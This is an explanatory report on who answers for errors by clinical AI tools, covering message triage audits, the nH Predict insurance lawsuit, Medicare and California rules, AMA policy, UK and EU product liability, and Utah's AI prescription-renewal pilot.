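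Informal wording is another difficulty. About 59% of real messages contained colloquialisms, compared with 20% of the test messages that physicians had scripted. A tool that does well on invented text, like the referrals that Paris and colleagues used, may therefore do worse on what patients and busy doctors write. Basu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which a consumer chatbot underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, even though clinicians had written the cases.

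### The rule owner and the case owner

The last two rows of the table show the same system with different thresholds for classifying something as a hazard. At one threshold, it caught nearly every hazard but also flagged nearly everything else. At the other, it caught only four of 165 hazards, although that threshold was supposed to make it highly sensitive. The researchers attribute the contrast to the thresholds rather than to any real difference in ability.

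Choosing a threshold means deciding how many patients in danger may wait so that clinicians can read fewer harmless messages. This is a clinical decision, even if a technician enters the setting. The threshold also has to be tested, since a clinic that relied on the name "sensitivity-optimized" would have chosen the version that missed almost every message from a patient in danger.

The rule owner is the named person who decides on the categories, thresholds and exceptions, and who can switch the rule off. An exception might be that every message from a patient who had surgery in the past month goes to a nurse, however the software classifies it. The case owner is whoever handles a particular message, appointment or referral, and must follow the rule and pass on anything that does not seem to fit it.

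At the invented clinic, a senior nurse could be responsible for the rule that defines "routine", and the medical assistant for each message in her queue. If the rule classifies every question about new tablets as routine, the nurse is responsible for the message about the tight chest. If the rule requires any mention of the chest to go to a nurse, and the assistant reads the word and does nothing, the assistant is responsible. The nurse also needs real authority. If she lowers the threshold and the clinic gives her nobody to read the extra messages, the manager who refused the staff is responsible for the backlog.

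Office staff can fairly own cases only if the clinic gives them three things.

- **Permission to escalate.** A clerk who is worried by a message should be able to send it to a nurse without proving that the worry is justified. A simple way to arrange this is to let anyone make a message more urgent but only a clinician make it less urgent.
- **A category for "unsure".** A clerk who must choose between "urgent" and "routine" has to guess when she can't tell. Software often faces the same choice: *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications* set up urgency as a yes-or-no question. Messages marked "unsure" should reach a nurse within a fixed time, and if a fifth of all messages end up there, the rule is probably unclear.
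- **No duty to make clinical judgements.** "Assess the urgency of incoming messages" asks a clerk to do a nurse's work, whereas forwarding any message that mentions a symptom does not.

Some staff will escalate everything at first to protect themselves, and the rule owner can respond with better examples of what to forward. Even these staff probably wouldn't do much worse than software that flags 878 of every 1,000 messages.

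### Why a random audit misses urgent messages

A rule owner also has to find out whether the rule works. Reading a random sample of the messages marked routine, the obvious method, may reveal little, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 messages, 200 of them urgent. Its software finds 95% of the urgent messages and correctly classifies 90% of the rest as routine, performing far better than anything Basu and colleagues tested.

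| | Marked urgent | Marked routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Not urgent | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,170 | 8,830 | 10,000 |

Ten urgent messages are now among the 8,830 marked routine. The rule owner reads a random sample of 100 of these. Each missed message has a 100/8,830 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains none of the ten is about (1 − 100/8,830)^10, or 89%. The audit therefore has only about an 11% chance of finding any of them.

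The owner should therefore expect a clean audit. Even if the software had missed 100 urgent messages instead of ten, an audit of 100 messages would still find none of them about a third of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten missed messages, the owner would have to read about 2,300 messages, roughly a quarter of the pile.

The owner will learn more from the same hours by reading messages that are more likely to have been misclassified, such as those marked routine from patients who went to an emergency department, entered hospital, died or contacted the clinic again within a week. Suppose there are 300 such messages, including six of the ten that were missed. Reading all 300 would find those six, whereas a random sample of 300 would have about a 29% chance of including any of the ten. This requires the clinic to link its messages to its appointments and hospital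 reports. *Unseen Insights* had no such links, so it could not verify how urgent any message had been.

This check finds an error only after the patient has become worse, so the owner also needs an earlier one. Clinicians can collect 200 real messages they have already judged urgent and run them through the software before the clinic starts using it and after every update. Software that misses 5% of urgent messages would miss about ten of the 200, and the owner could distinguish it in a morning from software that misses half.

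Two smaller groups of messages are also worth reading regularly: those that scored just below the threshold, and those that staff escalated although the software had marked them routine. A random audit is still useful because it can reveal a kind of error that nobody thought to look for.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Insurers also classify patients, and their classifications can determine whether a patient gets care. The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth has used it for Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits to many older Americans.

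*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, written by an industry critic and published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The lawsuit, filed in November 2023, alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians to end coverage.

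The "90% error rate" that posts about the case often give the tool comes from the plaintiffs' claim that more than 90% of appealed denials are overturned, reported in Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025). According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the plaintiffs also say in the complaint that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure may exaggerate how often denials are wrong. The plaintiffs also accuse UnitedHealth of granting appeals late in the process so that nobody completes it. If that is true, some reversals are weak evidence that the denial was wrong.

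But low appeal rates are also bad for patients, because a wrong denial stands if nobody challenges it. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, and patients or their doctors appealed only about 12% of those denials. An insurer that relies on appeals to find its errors can miss them, as can a clinic that relies on a small audit.

UnitedHealth replies that the tool guides care and does not decide coverage. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists. They use nH Predict to plan for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care. They may approve coverage but may not deny it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether a stay is medically necessary, the case goes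 to one of about 122 medical directors. These physicians apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and, UnitedHealth says, do not rely on nH Predict.

If this description is accurate, the arrangement has a real strength, since only a physician can refuse care. However, according to the memorandum, coordinators also use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies, though they make the final choice of date. A patient whose prediction is wrongly short may be reviewed sooner, and coverage can end at any review. The prediction can therefore affect care even if no physician sees it. Under the criterion, a clinician must own the rule that connects the prediction to the review date, whether or not UnitedHealth wins the case.

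A physician needs time and freedom to decide correctly after an early review, so UnitedHealth could defend such a review as harmless only if the physician has both. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth set a target in 2023 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Such a target would leave staff little practical freedom to disagree with the prediction. In a separate lawsuit, patients allege that a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second, which is too fast for a doctor to read anything. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California on 30 October to let them represent three million members.

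### What the Minnesota court has decided

The court has not yet ruled on whether nH Predict decides coverage. In February 2025 it dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it let two contract claims proceed, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win without proving that any patient was medically entitled to a longer stay.

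The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid care coordinators and what its internal AI Review Board said about the tool, but not the source code or underlying data. It is sensible to require these documents because a policy giving physicians the final decision shows little about what happens to a physician or coordinator who disagrees with the software.

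The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the plaintiffs' account but does not prove it, because UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth's staff and software at the same time, and stricter human reviewers could have caused the increase.

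Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and the court expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August the two sides were arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) presents overpaid premiums as one measure of the harm, arguing that members paid for a review by clinicians and so paid too much if software did the work. On that theory, even a member whose stay was correctly refused could have lost money.

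### Rules for insurers that use AI

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, says in guidance on its April 2023 rule that an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need care. But the insurer may not end the care based on that prediction alone; the patient must no longer meet the requirements for that level of care. An algorithm does not comply if it relies on a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, physician's recommendations or clinical notes. McDermott Will & Emery's *CMS Releases Guidance on Coverage Criteria, Use of AI and More* adds that an insurer may not use AI as the only ground for refusing to admit a patient to hospital.

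CMS also makes the insurer responsible for ensuring that its algorithm follows the coverage rules, according to JD Supra. An insurer therefore can't excuse a non-compliant tool by blaming the company that built it. The word "alone" is more open to dispute, because a physician who glances at the chart and then agrees with the prediction has not, at least formally, relied on the prediction alone.

California has a similar law for insurers it regulates. The California Legislature's *California SB 1120* (2024) took effect in January 2025 and covers health plans and their contractors. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) explains that a licensed health care professional must still make an individual determination for each member, and that the law is meant to stop software from denying or delaying treatment. Delay matters because a wrong classification can affect when patients receive care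 as well as whether they do. The tool itself must also use specified information and apply it fairly. A health plan that wilfully breaks these rules commits a crime, according to the California Legislature's summary.

Both sets of rules require a person to consider each patient before the insurer refuses care, so a clinical rule owner is not enough. It is reasonable to require more here than for message sorting, because deciding that a nursing stay is medically unnecessary involves judging what the patient needs, while a clerk can forward a message without making that judgement. For refusals of care, both the rule owner and the case owner must therefore be clinicians.

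The AMA wants stricter rules, and in June 2026 its House of Delegates adopted a policy opposing the use of autonomous or semiautonomous AI as a substitute for physician review in coverage decisions. The AMA also wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind a refusal, which would give patients something specific to challenge on appeal. Physicians have their own interest in this because refusals create work for them and can cost them income, but that does not make the proposals wrong.

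For a rule owner, the most useful part of the AMA policy is its call for a full review every year and further audits after significant changes to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. A clinic could adopt the same schedule for its message-sorting software, because an update can change which messages count as routine even if no one at the clinic changes the threshold.

The question may soon affect more patients. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that Medicare is piloting WISeR, a program that explores using AI to speed up prior authorization, the approval of care before a patient receives it. Senate Democrats have introduced a resolution to roll back the pilot. Traditional Medicare required fewer than 400,000 such reviews in 2023, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, while Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million.

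## What healthcare organisations and AI developers answer for

Medicare makes an insurer responsible for the algorithms it uses, even if another company built them. The law is often less clear about errors in hospitals and clinics. *AI liability*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites a World Health Organization survey of Europe, released in November 2025, in which fewer than one in ten countries had a standard for who is liable when an AI system makes an error. The United States has no coordinated national approach either.

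A clinic shouldn't wait for the law to settle who is responsible for AI outputs. Its reviewers can catch errors only if they have the time, information and authority, which usually come from the clinic or the company that built the system.

### The control principle

Under the control principle, responsibility for an output should follow authority, control, knowledge of the risk and the ability to prevent harm. The AMA uses these four grounds in its framework for agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks with some independence), released on 13 October 2026. According to Kallur's summary, the AMA directs healthcare providers to assign accountability to each participant on this basis.

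In the tight-chest case, different parties meet different grounds for responsibility. The clinic's managers had the authority to decide which messages skip the nurse. The developer had the most control over how the model reads a message. If its tests showed that the model often misses symptoms patients mention in passing, the developer also knew about the risk. The medical assistant was the last person who could have prevented the harm, but she had no authority over the dose and may not have known that the message was dangerous.

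The principle includes no formula for weighing the four grounds, so a court can't use it to decide whether the developer should pay 30% or 60% of the damages. It is more useful for assigning duties before anything goes wrong. A party that knows about a risk but can't control it should warn the party that can, and a party that can control a risk but knows little about it should find out more.

Without that duty to find out, a hospital that never tested its software, and so knew of no faults, would seem to answer for less than one that tested its software and found a fault. "Knowledge of the risk" therefore has to include what a party could have learned with reasonable effort.

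### What a deployer owes

The organisation that deploys the software chooses it, decides who reads its outputs and can stop using it. It is therefore responsible for selecting suitable software, testing it locally, providing staff to review its outputs, monitoring the results and being able to switch it off.

Selecting a tool means matching it to the patients and the task. In the Alabama heart-screening case, an expert's main complaint was that the clinic had used the programme on a man far too young for it. According to Kallur, the AMA's framework also starts by establishing what clinical function the AI performs, for which patients and in what setting.

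Local testing matters because a tool can work well where its developer tested it and badly elsewhere. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the technology company Cognizant, gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model. Many hospitals used the model to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an external validation study. The FDA had not cleared the model, so only the hospitals' own governance applied to it. Even a small local test could reveal such a fault. If a hospital ran the model on the records of 60 past sepsis patients, it would expect the model to miss about 40 of them at that rate.

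*Clinical Domain*, a chapter on AI governance, reports better results at the Cleveland Clinic, where sepsis software identified 46% more cases than older tools and gave a tenth as many false alerts across more than 760,000 patient encounters. The chapter attributes this partly to careful local validation and continued monitoring. However, the figures come from the clinic itself, and a better model might have produced much of the improvement without that validation and monitoring.

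A manager who sets the staffing level for reviewing AI drafts should answer for the errors that a rushed reviewer misses, because the manager can calculate beforehand how much time the reviews need. If a clinic receives 600 drafts a day and a proper check takes two minutes, it needs 20 hours of reviewers' time each day. If it gives one person four hours, that person has 24 seconds per draft.

Monitoring is necessary because software that passes its first test can perform worse later if the patients, the staff's habits or the software change. The hospital is well placed to notice a decline because it can see what happens to its patients afterwards. *AI liability* recommends testing a tool again after any material update or change in how staff use it.

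The deployer also needs someone who can switch the tool off at any hour without a committee's approval, and another way to do the tool's work once it is off. A clinic that bought message-sorting software and then dismissed the nurses who used to sort the messages can't safely turn the software off, even if its policy gives someone the power to do so.

A few of these duties are becoming law. California has enacted a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI tools, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*. The duty falls on the facility because a clinician can't do much about a manager who punishes disagreement with the software.

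### What a developer owes

A hospital cannot retrain most of the models it buys or see how the developer tested them. The developer is therefore responsible for a model's design, for stating its limits and for announcing changes to it.

AI developers design the screen as well as the model. They decide whether a kidney test result appears with its date and how many clicks it takes to reject a suggestion. These choices affect how many errors reviewers catch, so developers share responsibility for errors that reviewers miss, even if the model meets its advertised accuracy.

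Stated limits help only if they are specific. "AI can make mistakes, so check all outputs" doesn't tell a reviewer what to look for. A developer could test the model and report results like these invented ones: "In our tests the model missed 9% of urgent messages in English and 24% in Spanish, and we have not tested it on messages about children." That would allow a clinic to send some messages straight to a nurse. In an earlier policy on transparency, the AMA called for clinical AI tools to include safety and efficacy data and explanations that physicians can interpret and act on.

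An update can invalidate a hospital's testing, so developers should announce updates in advance. Suppose a clinic's software marks 60% of messages routine one week and 75% the next, after an unannounced update. The senior nurse responsible for the sorting rule might spend days looking for a cause in the clinic. Before the update, the developer should tell her what will change and how it tested the new version, and should let her keep the old version until she has tested the new one. The FDA finalised guidance in August 2025 on plans in which developers of AI-enabled devices set out future modifications and how they will test and monitor them.

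A tool may also have more than one developer. A company that sells record software may build its drafting feature on another company's LLM, and the clinic may have a contract only with the seller. The seller should answer to the clinic for the LLM as well, because the seller chose it and can test it in the finished product. The seller can seek compensation from the LLM's developer if the LLM is worse than promised.

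### How contracts shift liability to the user

A contract can separate the party that controls a risk from the party that pays for it. KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a common pattern in which the developer disclaims responsibility for the output while a clinician reviews and signs it. Four types of clause can produce this result:

- A final-decision clause leaves all clinical decisions to the customer, which makes it harder to argue that the developer had a duty to the patient. The Alabama clinic's licence had one.
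- A disclaimer of warranties states that the developer does not promise accurate outputs, so the hospital may be unable to sue for breach of contract when they are wrong.
- A liability cap limits what the hospital can recover from the developer, often to some multiple of the fees it has paid.
- An indemnification clause makes one party cover the other's losses, for example by requiring the hospital to reimburse the developer for whatever a patient wins from it.

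Suppose a patient wins $2 million, and a court finds the developer 60% responsible and the hospital 40%. If a court enforces their contract, its clauses could change who finally pays.

| Contract | Developer pays | Hospital pays |
|---|---|---|
| No clause about liability | $1.2 million | $0.8 million |
| The hospital pays the patient in full, and the contract caps its claim against the developer at $100,000 | $0.1 million | $1.9 million |
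| The hospital indemnifies the developer | Nothing | $2 million |

The patient receives the same amount each time and may never learn about the contract. But in the last row, the developer has lost most of its financial reason to fix the fault, while the hospital now has a strong reason to fix it but may be unable to.

Some indemnities are consistent with the control principle. If a hospital uses a tool meant for adults on children despite a clear warning, it should cover the developer's losses. If an unannounced update causes harm, the developer should cover the hospital's losses. A fair contract would make each side pay for its own failures to meet its duties. But a small clinic may be unable to negotiate one if its record software comes from a large company that offers every customer the same terms. Legislation could help such clinics more than advice about contracts would.

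### The AMA's proposals of autumn 2026

The AMA published four documents on AI accountability in about a month. It represents physicians, who would benefit if liability moved to developers and hospitals, so its arguments deserve the same scrutiny as a developer's.

The 13 October framework is the least partisan of the four. Kallur explains that it covers accountability, the evidence that the AI can perform its function, what happens if it fails, and what the AI may do and under whose oversight. Its main idea is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence", so an AI system's permissions could grow or shrink as its performance becomes clearer. KFF notes that the framework sets no requirements for physicians or developers. The AMA says it will use the framework's questions to guide its work on liability, licensing and regulation.

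Later that month, the AMA published an issue brief on liability that splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets developers' indemnification clauses, as Bruce (2026) reported on 29 October in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. The AMA considers it unreasonable to expect physicians to protect patients from clinical AI when they do not control much of how it is built and used, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. This applies the control principle to physicians, and the experiments on automation bias support it.

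The AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy on AI liability on 9 November. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA will seek laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation. When a defective product harms a patient, the AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable instead of the physician. Bettelheim adds that the AMA wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The AMA also wants hospitals, insurers and technology vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product.

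The proposal on required use fits the control principle well, since a physician who must use a tool cannot choose it. Insurance also fits the principle well, because without it a small developer could control a risk but be unable to pay for the harm.

The other protections are harder to justify in full. A law that protected every physician who rejected AI advice would weaken the standard of care, because it would cover those who ignored an accurate warning without reading it as well as those who had a good reason. A rule that moved all liability for defective products to the developer would have a similar problem. In the warfarin case, the software's advice was unsafe, but the GP knew that the patient had been ill and could have refused to raise the dose. The control principle would hold both the developer and the GP responsible, while this rule would excuse the GP.

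The AMA also changes its position in this policy by asking for new legislation. In 2023, it wanted physicians' liability for AI to be limited and to follow existing legal approaches, according to HIT Consultant (2023).

The fourth document, announced on 12 November, came from a forum the AMA held with the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline physicians. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026) lists its priorities as modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. Medical boards can discipline a physician whom no patient has sued, so the liability laws the AMA wants might not protect that physician. KFF reports that the Federation convened a workgroup in October to draft recommendations for boards that oversee the use of clinical AI.

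The AMA's coding panel has proposed billing codes for analyses that algorithms produce without a physician involved at the point of care, such as interpretations of scans or heart rhythms. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* explains that hospitals could seek payment for these outputs, and that a billing code would not mean the FDA had cleared the software. A hospital that charges for an analysis no physician performed would have a weak argument for holding a physician responsible for it.

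### What hospitals and device makers want

Bettelheim reports that hospitals also generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI systems perform, because the systems' opacity makes flaws hard to identify. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices. It opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

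Neither hospitals nor developers can do all the monitoring. A developer can compare results from a hundred hospitals and see that its model does worse on older scanners, but it usually cannot see that a patient died after a model marked her message as routine. The hospital can see that death, but it might take years to collect enough cases to recognise a pattern. The hospital should therefore report suspected failures to the developer, and the developer should investigate them and warn its other customers. AdvaMed's concern about burdens is a reason to require less monitoring of a tool that drafts appointment reminders than of one that looks for tumours.

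Negotiations between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them appear to have stalled. Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI, calls this a "standoff" in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). Hospitals worry particularly that agents could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information. Anderson explains that healthcare providers remain liable in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool. This rule favours AI companies while the standoff lasts, so they have less reason than hospitals to compromise.

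### The British case for treating AI as a product

The MPS, the British organisation behind the warfarin example, wants Parliament to change who can be sued. In *Closing the AI liability gap* (June 2026), it argues that UK law should treat AI systems as products subject to strict liability. An injured person would then have to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

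The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products in the UK. It was written for physical goods, and the MPS argues that AI software does not readily qualify as a product under it. Patients can sue the manufacturer of a faulty hip implant under the Act, but may have to sue a clinician for negligence if faulty software harms them. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make product safety rules that might cover some AI tools, but it does not specify who is liable for harm.

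The MPS gives a hypothetical example of the problem. A 64-year-old man has had a dry cough for three months, and his GP sends him for a chest X-ray to rule out cancer. An AI system screens the image first and flags nothing. Reassured by this, a consultant radiologist reports no significant abnormality apart from a prominent area near the right lung, which she attributes to the shape of a blood vessel. The GP treats the man for possible reflux. Six months later, further scans show lung cancer that has spread to his bones, and he dies within months.

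The MPS thinks both the radiologist and the developer should be liable. This is more balanced than a rule that replaces the physician's liability with the developer's. The radiologist had the image in front of her, and a later review found an abnormality that should have led to further investigation. But the MPS leaves out the hospital, which may have chosen to show radiologists the AI's result before they formed their own opinion. If so, the hospital made automation bias more likely and should share the responsibility.

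The example also raises a difficulty for strict liability, because an error does not necessarily make a product defective. The MPS reasons that the developer should be liable because the AI's analysis was wrong, but under the 1987 Act a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. Suppose a developer accurately states that its model misses 5% of tumours, and experts consider that a good result. One missed tumour would not show that the model was defective, and the patient's family might still have a claim only against the radiologist. Strict liability would help most when a model performs worse than it should, or when the developer hid the model's limits.

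The MPS expects reform to encourage doctors to use AI and to make tools safer, because developers who pay for defects have more reason to prevent them. It also acknowledges that reform would protect the National Health Service and doctors who insure themselves from some costs. The MPS has an interest in this too, because it defends doctors against claims. The government may have to respond soon, since the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, is reviewing product liability and is expected to consult the public in the second half of 2026.

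### The European Union's rules

The European Union (EU) has separate laws for deployers' duties and for compensation. Article 26 of its AI Act sets out what the deployers of "high-risk" AI systems must do. According to Cognizant, they must:

- follow the instructions supplied with the system;
- put people in charge of overseeing it who are competent, trained and authorised to do so;
- monitor how the system operates;
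- keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months;
- inform the provider and the authorities immediately of a serious incident.

The list resembles the deployer's duties under the control principle, and it makes the hospital responsible for choosing a capable reviewer. Time is the least certain of the conditions for meaningful review. Article 26 also requires that overseers have "the necessary support", which a court could read as including enough time, but it sets no minimum amount of time.

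The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short. In the MPS's example, nobody found the man's cancer for six months. A hospital that deleted its logs after the minimum period might have lost the record of what the AI system reported by the time his family asked about it. Hospitals should keep logs of clinical outputs for as long as a patient could bring a claim.

Hospitals also have longer to prepare than the original Act allowed. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems.

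The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with compensation and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Liability can extend beyond the manufacturer to importers and to anyone who substantially modifies a product after its sale. A hospital that retrains a purchased model should therefore find out whether it has taken on some of the developer's liability. A developer may also be liable for a harmful update released years after the sale. The MPS wants the UK to borrow from the directive.

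The directive also makes claims easier to prove. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a patient to prove that a product was defective or caused the harm, a court may presume the defect or the causal link, provided that it is at least likely. The family of the man with lung cancer might therefore not have to explain why the model missed his tumour.

Developers cannot use a contract to limit or exclude this liability. The MPS takes this to cover contracts with healthcare organisations as well as with patients, but the directive's ban protects the injured person. The directive would ensure that a patient could claim from the developer, but it would not settle who finally bears the cost. A developer might still have to pay the patient in full and then try to recover the money from a hospital under an indemnification clause.

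The UK government has not indicated that it will adopt similar rules for Great Britain. The MPS expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026 because of the region's post-Brexit arrangements. Two patients harmed by the same software, one in Belfast and one in Liverpool, could then have different rights against its developer.

### Utah's test of AI prescription renewals

If no clinician approves an output, there is no reviewer to blame for its errors. Utah is testing this with Doctronic, a startup whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. But Utah officials waived the requirements, and the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

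Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a test of AI software that renews prescriptions. After a patient confirms that they are in Utah, the software reviews their prescription history and asks clinical questions. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy for a $4 fee. It should refer uncertain cases to a physician. The test covers 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, injectables and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The software can renew only what a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and may not change a treatment.

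In Utah's AI prescribing pilot, physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, after which the software may renew that class on its own. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results for the first five months, when a physician still reviewed every recommendation. The software proposed a renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest. Physicians agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and 69% of the referrals.

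| Per 1,000 requests | Number |
|---|---|
| Software proposed renewal and the physician agreed | 655 |
| Software proposed renewal but the physician wanted more information | 65 |
| Software referred the case and the physician agreed | 193 |
| Software referred the case and the physician thought it overcautious | 87 |

The 65 cases matter most for the next phase, because without a reviewer those prescriptions would have gone to the pharmacy. They were not necessarily harmful, since a physician may have wanted a recent laboratory result that would have turned out normal. But checking such results first is much of what a physician contributes to a renewal. The 91% may also overstate how well the software did, because the physicians judged each renewal on information the software had gathered and had no reason to object if it never asked about a new symptom.

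A review of 250 prescriptions is also too small to reveal rare errors reliably. If the software makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 1,000, there is about a 78% chance (0.999^250) that 250 renewals will include none. Even if all 250 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate might be acceptable for a skin cream but not for a medicine that can cause internal bleeding. Physicians should therefore keep checking a sample of renewals after the software starts renewing a class of drugs autonomously, and check more of them for riskier drugs.

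Utah's medical licensing board wants the test stopped. In April it complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact and argued that a renewal requires a new assessment of doses, side effects and drug interactions. The state's AI policy office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, which addresses the concern about current patients but not later ones. The AMA's June 2026 policy would also rule out the autonomous phase. It requires autonomous tools to work at the direction of the treating physician, according to Henry in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*.

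There is also a good case for the test, because people who run out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment may be harmed by the delay, and busy physicians don't assess every renewal as carefully as the board describes. A fair comparison would count harm from late or careless renewals by people as well as harm from the software. The five-month results don't include this comparison because they measure agreement with physicians, not what happened to patients.

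Under the control principle, responsibility in the autonomous phase is fairly clear. Doctronic develops and operates the software, writes its questions, can make it more cautious or stop it, and is best placed to know its error rate. Suppose a man uses the software to renew a blood pressure medicine, and its questions don't cover the over-the-counter painkillers he also takes, which can damage his kidneys when combined with the medicine. Doctronic should answer for the missing question, not his original physician, who may not know about the renewal. Utah's officials should answer for waiving the usual requirements and for setting the number of renewals that physicians must review.

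Doctronic has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI system to the same standard of accountability as a physician. Insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient will be paid, but an insurer normally pays only what the insured party owes. According to TechTarget's summary of her commentary, Michelle Mello of Stanford finds Doctronic's contract with Utah unclear about the company's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. The state should settle this before the software works alone. An injured patient could also be paid without learning what went wrong, so Doctronic should name a physician who can investigate errors and suspend renewals.

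Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its adoption without the scrutiny the tool first received. Utah could reduce this risk by requiring review of another 250 prescriptions after any major change to the software.

### Whether shared responsibility means nobody acts

Dividing responsibility among developers, organisations and clinicians could make each of them less careful. Suppose the software a clinic uses to sort patient messages begins to miss urgent ones in March. The developer assumes its customers will report problems. The clinic's technical staff assume the developer is monitoring the model, and the nurses assume the technical staff are. By June all three have noticed something odd, but none of them has stopped the software.

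This is a serious objection to sharing a single duty, but it is less serious if the parties divide the work into separate duties and assign each to one role. The invented clinic could do this as follows.

| Duty | Role that answers for it |
|---|---|
| Choose the software and read its stated limits | Medical director |
| Test it before use and after each update | Clinical informatics lead |
| Give reviewers enough time | Practice manager |
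| Look for missed urgent messages every week | Senior nurse who owns the sorting rule |
| Switch the software off when it seems unsafe | Nurse in charge of the shift |
| Warn the clinic about updates and known faults | Named safety contact at the developer |

Under this arrangement, the senior nurse had to look for missed messages in March, whatever the developer was doing. Other people may still help her, and a clerk who notices the problem first knows whom to tell.

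*To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025) reports similar advice to hospitals from the AMA, which calls executive accountability the first step in adopting AI. Each leader should then delegate responsibilities within their own area. The article names eight kinds of executive who often take part, from the chief medical officer to the general counsel. They can bring useful knowledge to a decision, but making all eight responsible for monitoring could repeat the problem.

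Assigning someone a duty does not guarantee that they can carry it out. A practice manager with no budget for reviewers becomes another liability sink, held responsible for errors they lack the means to prevent. A very small clinic may have to give one physician four of the six duties, in which case it should buy fewer AI tools or choose ones that one person can realistically supervise.

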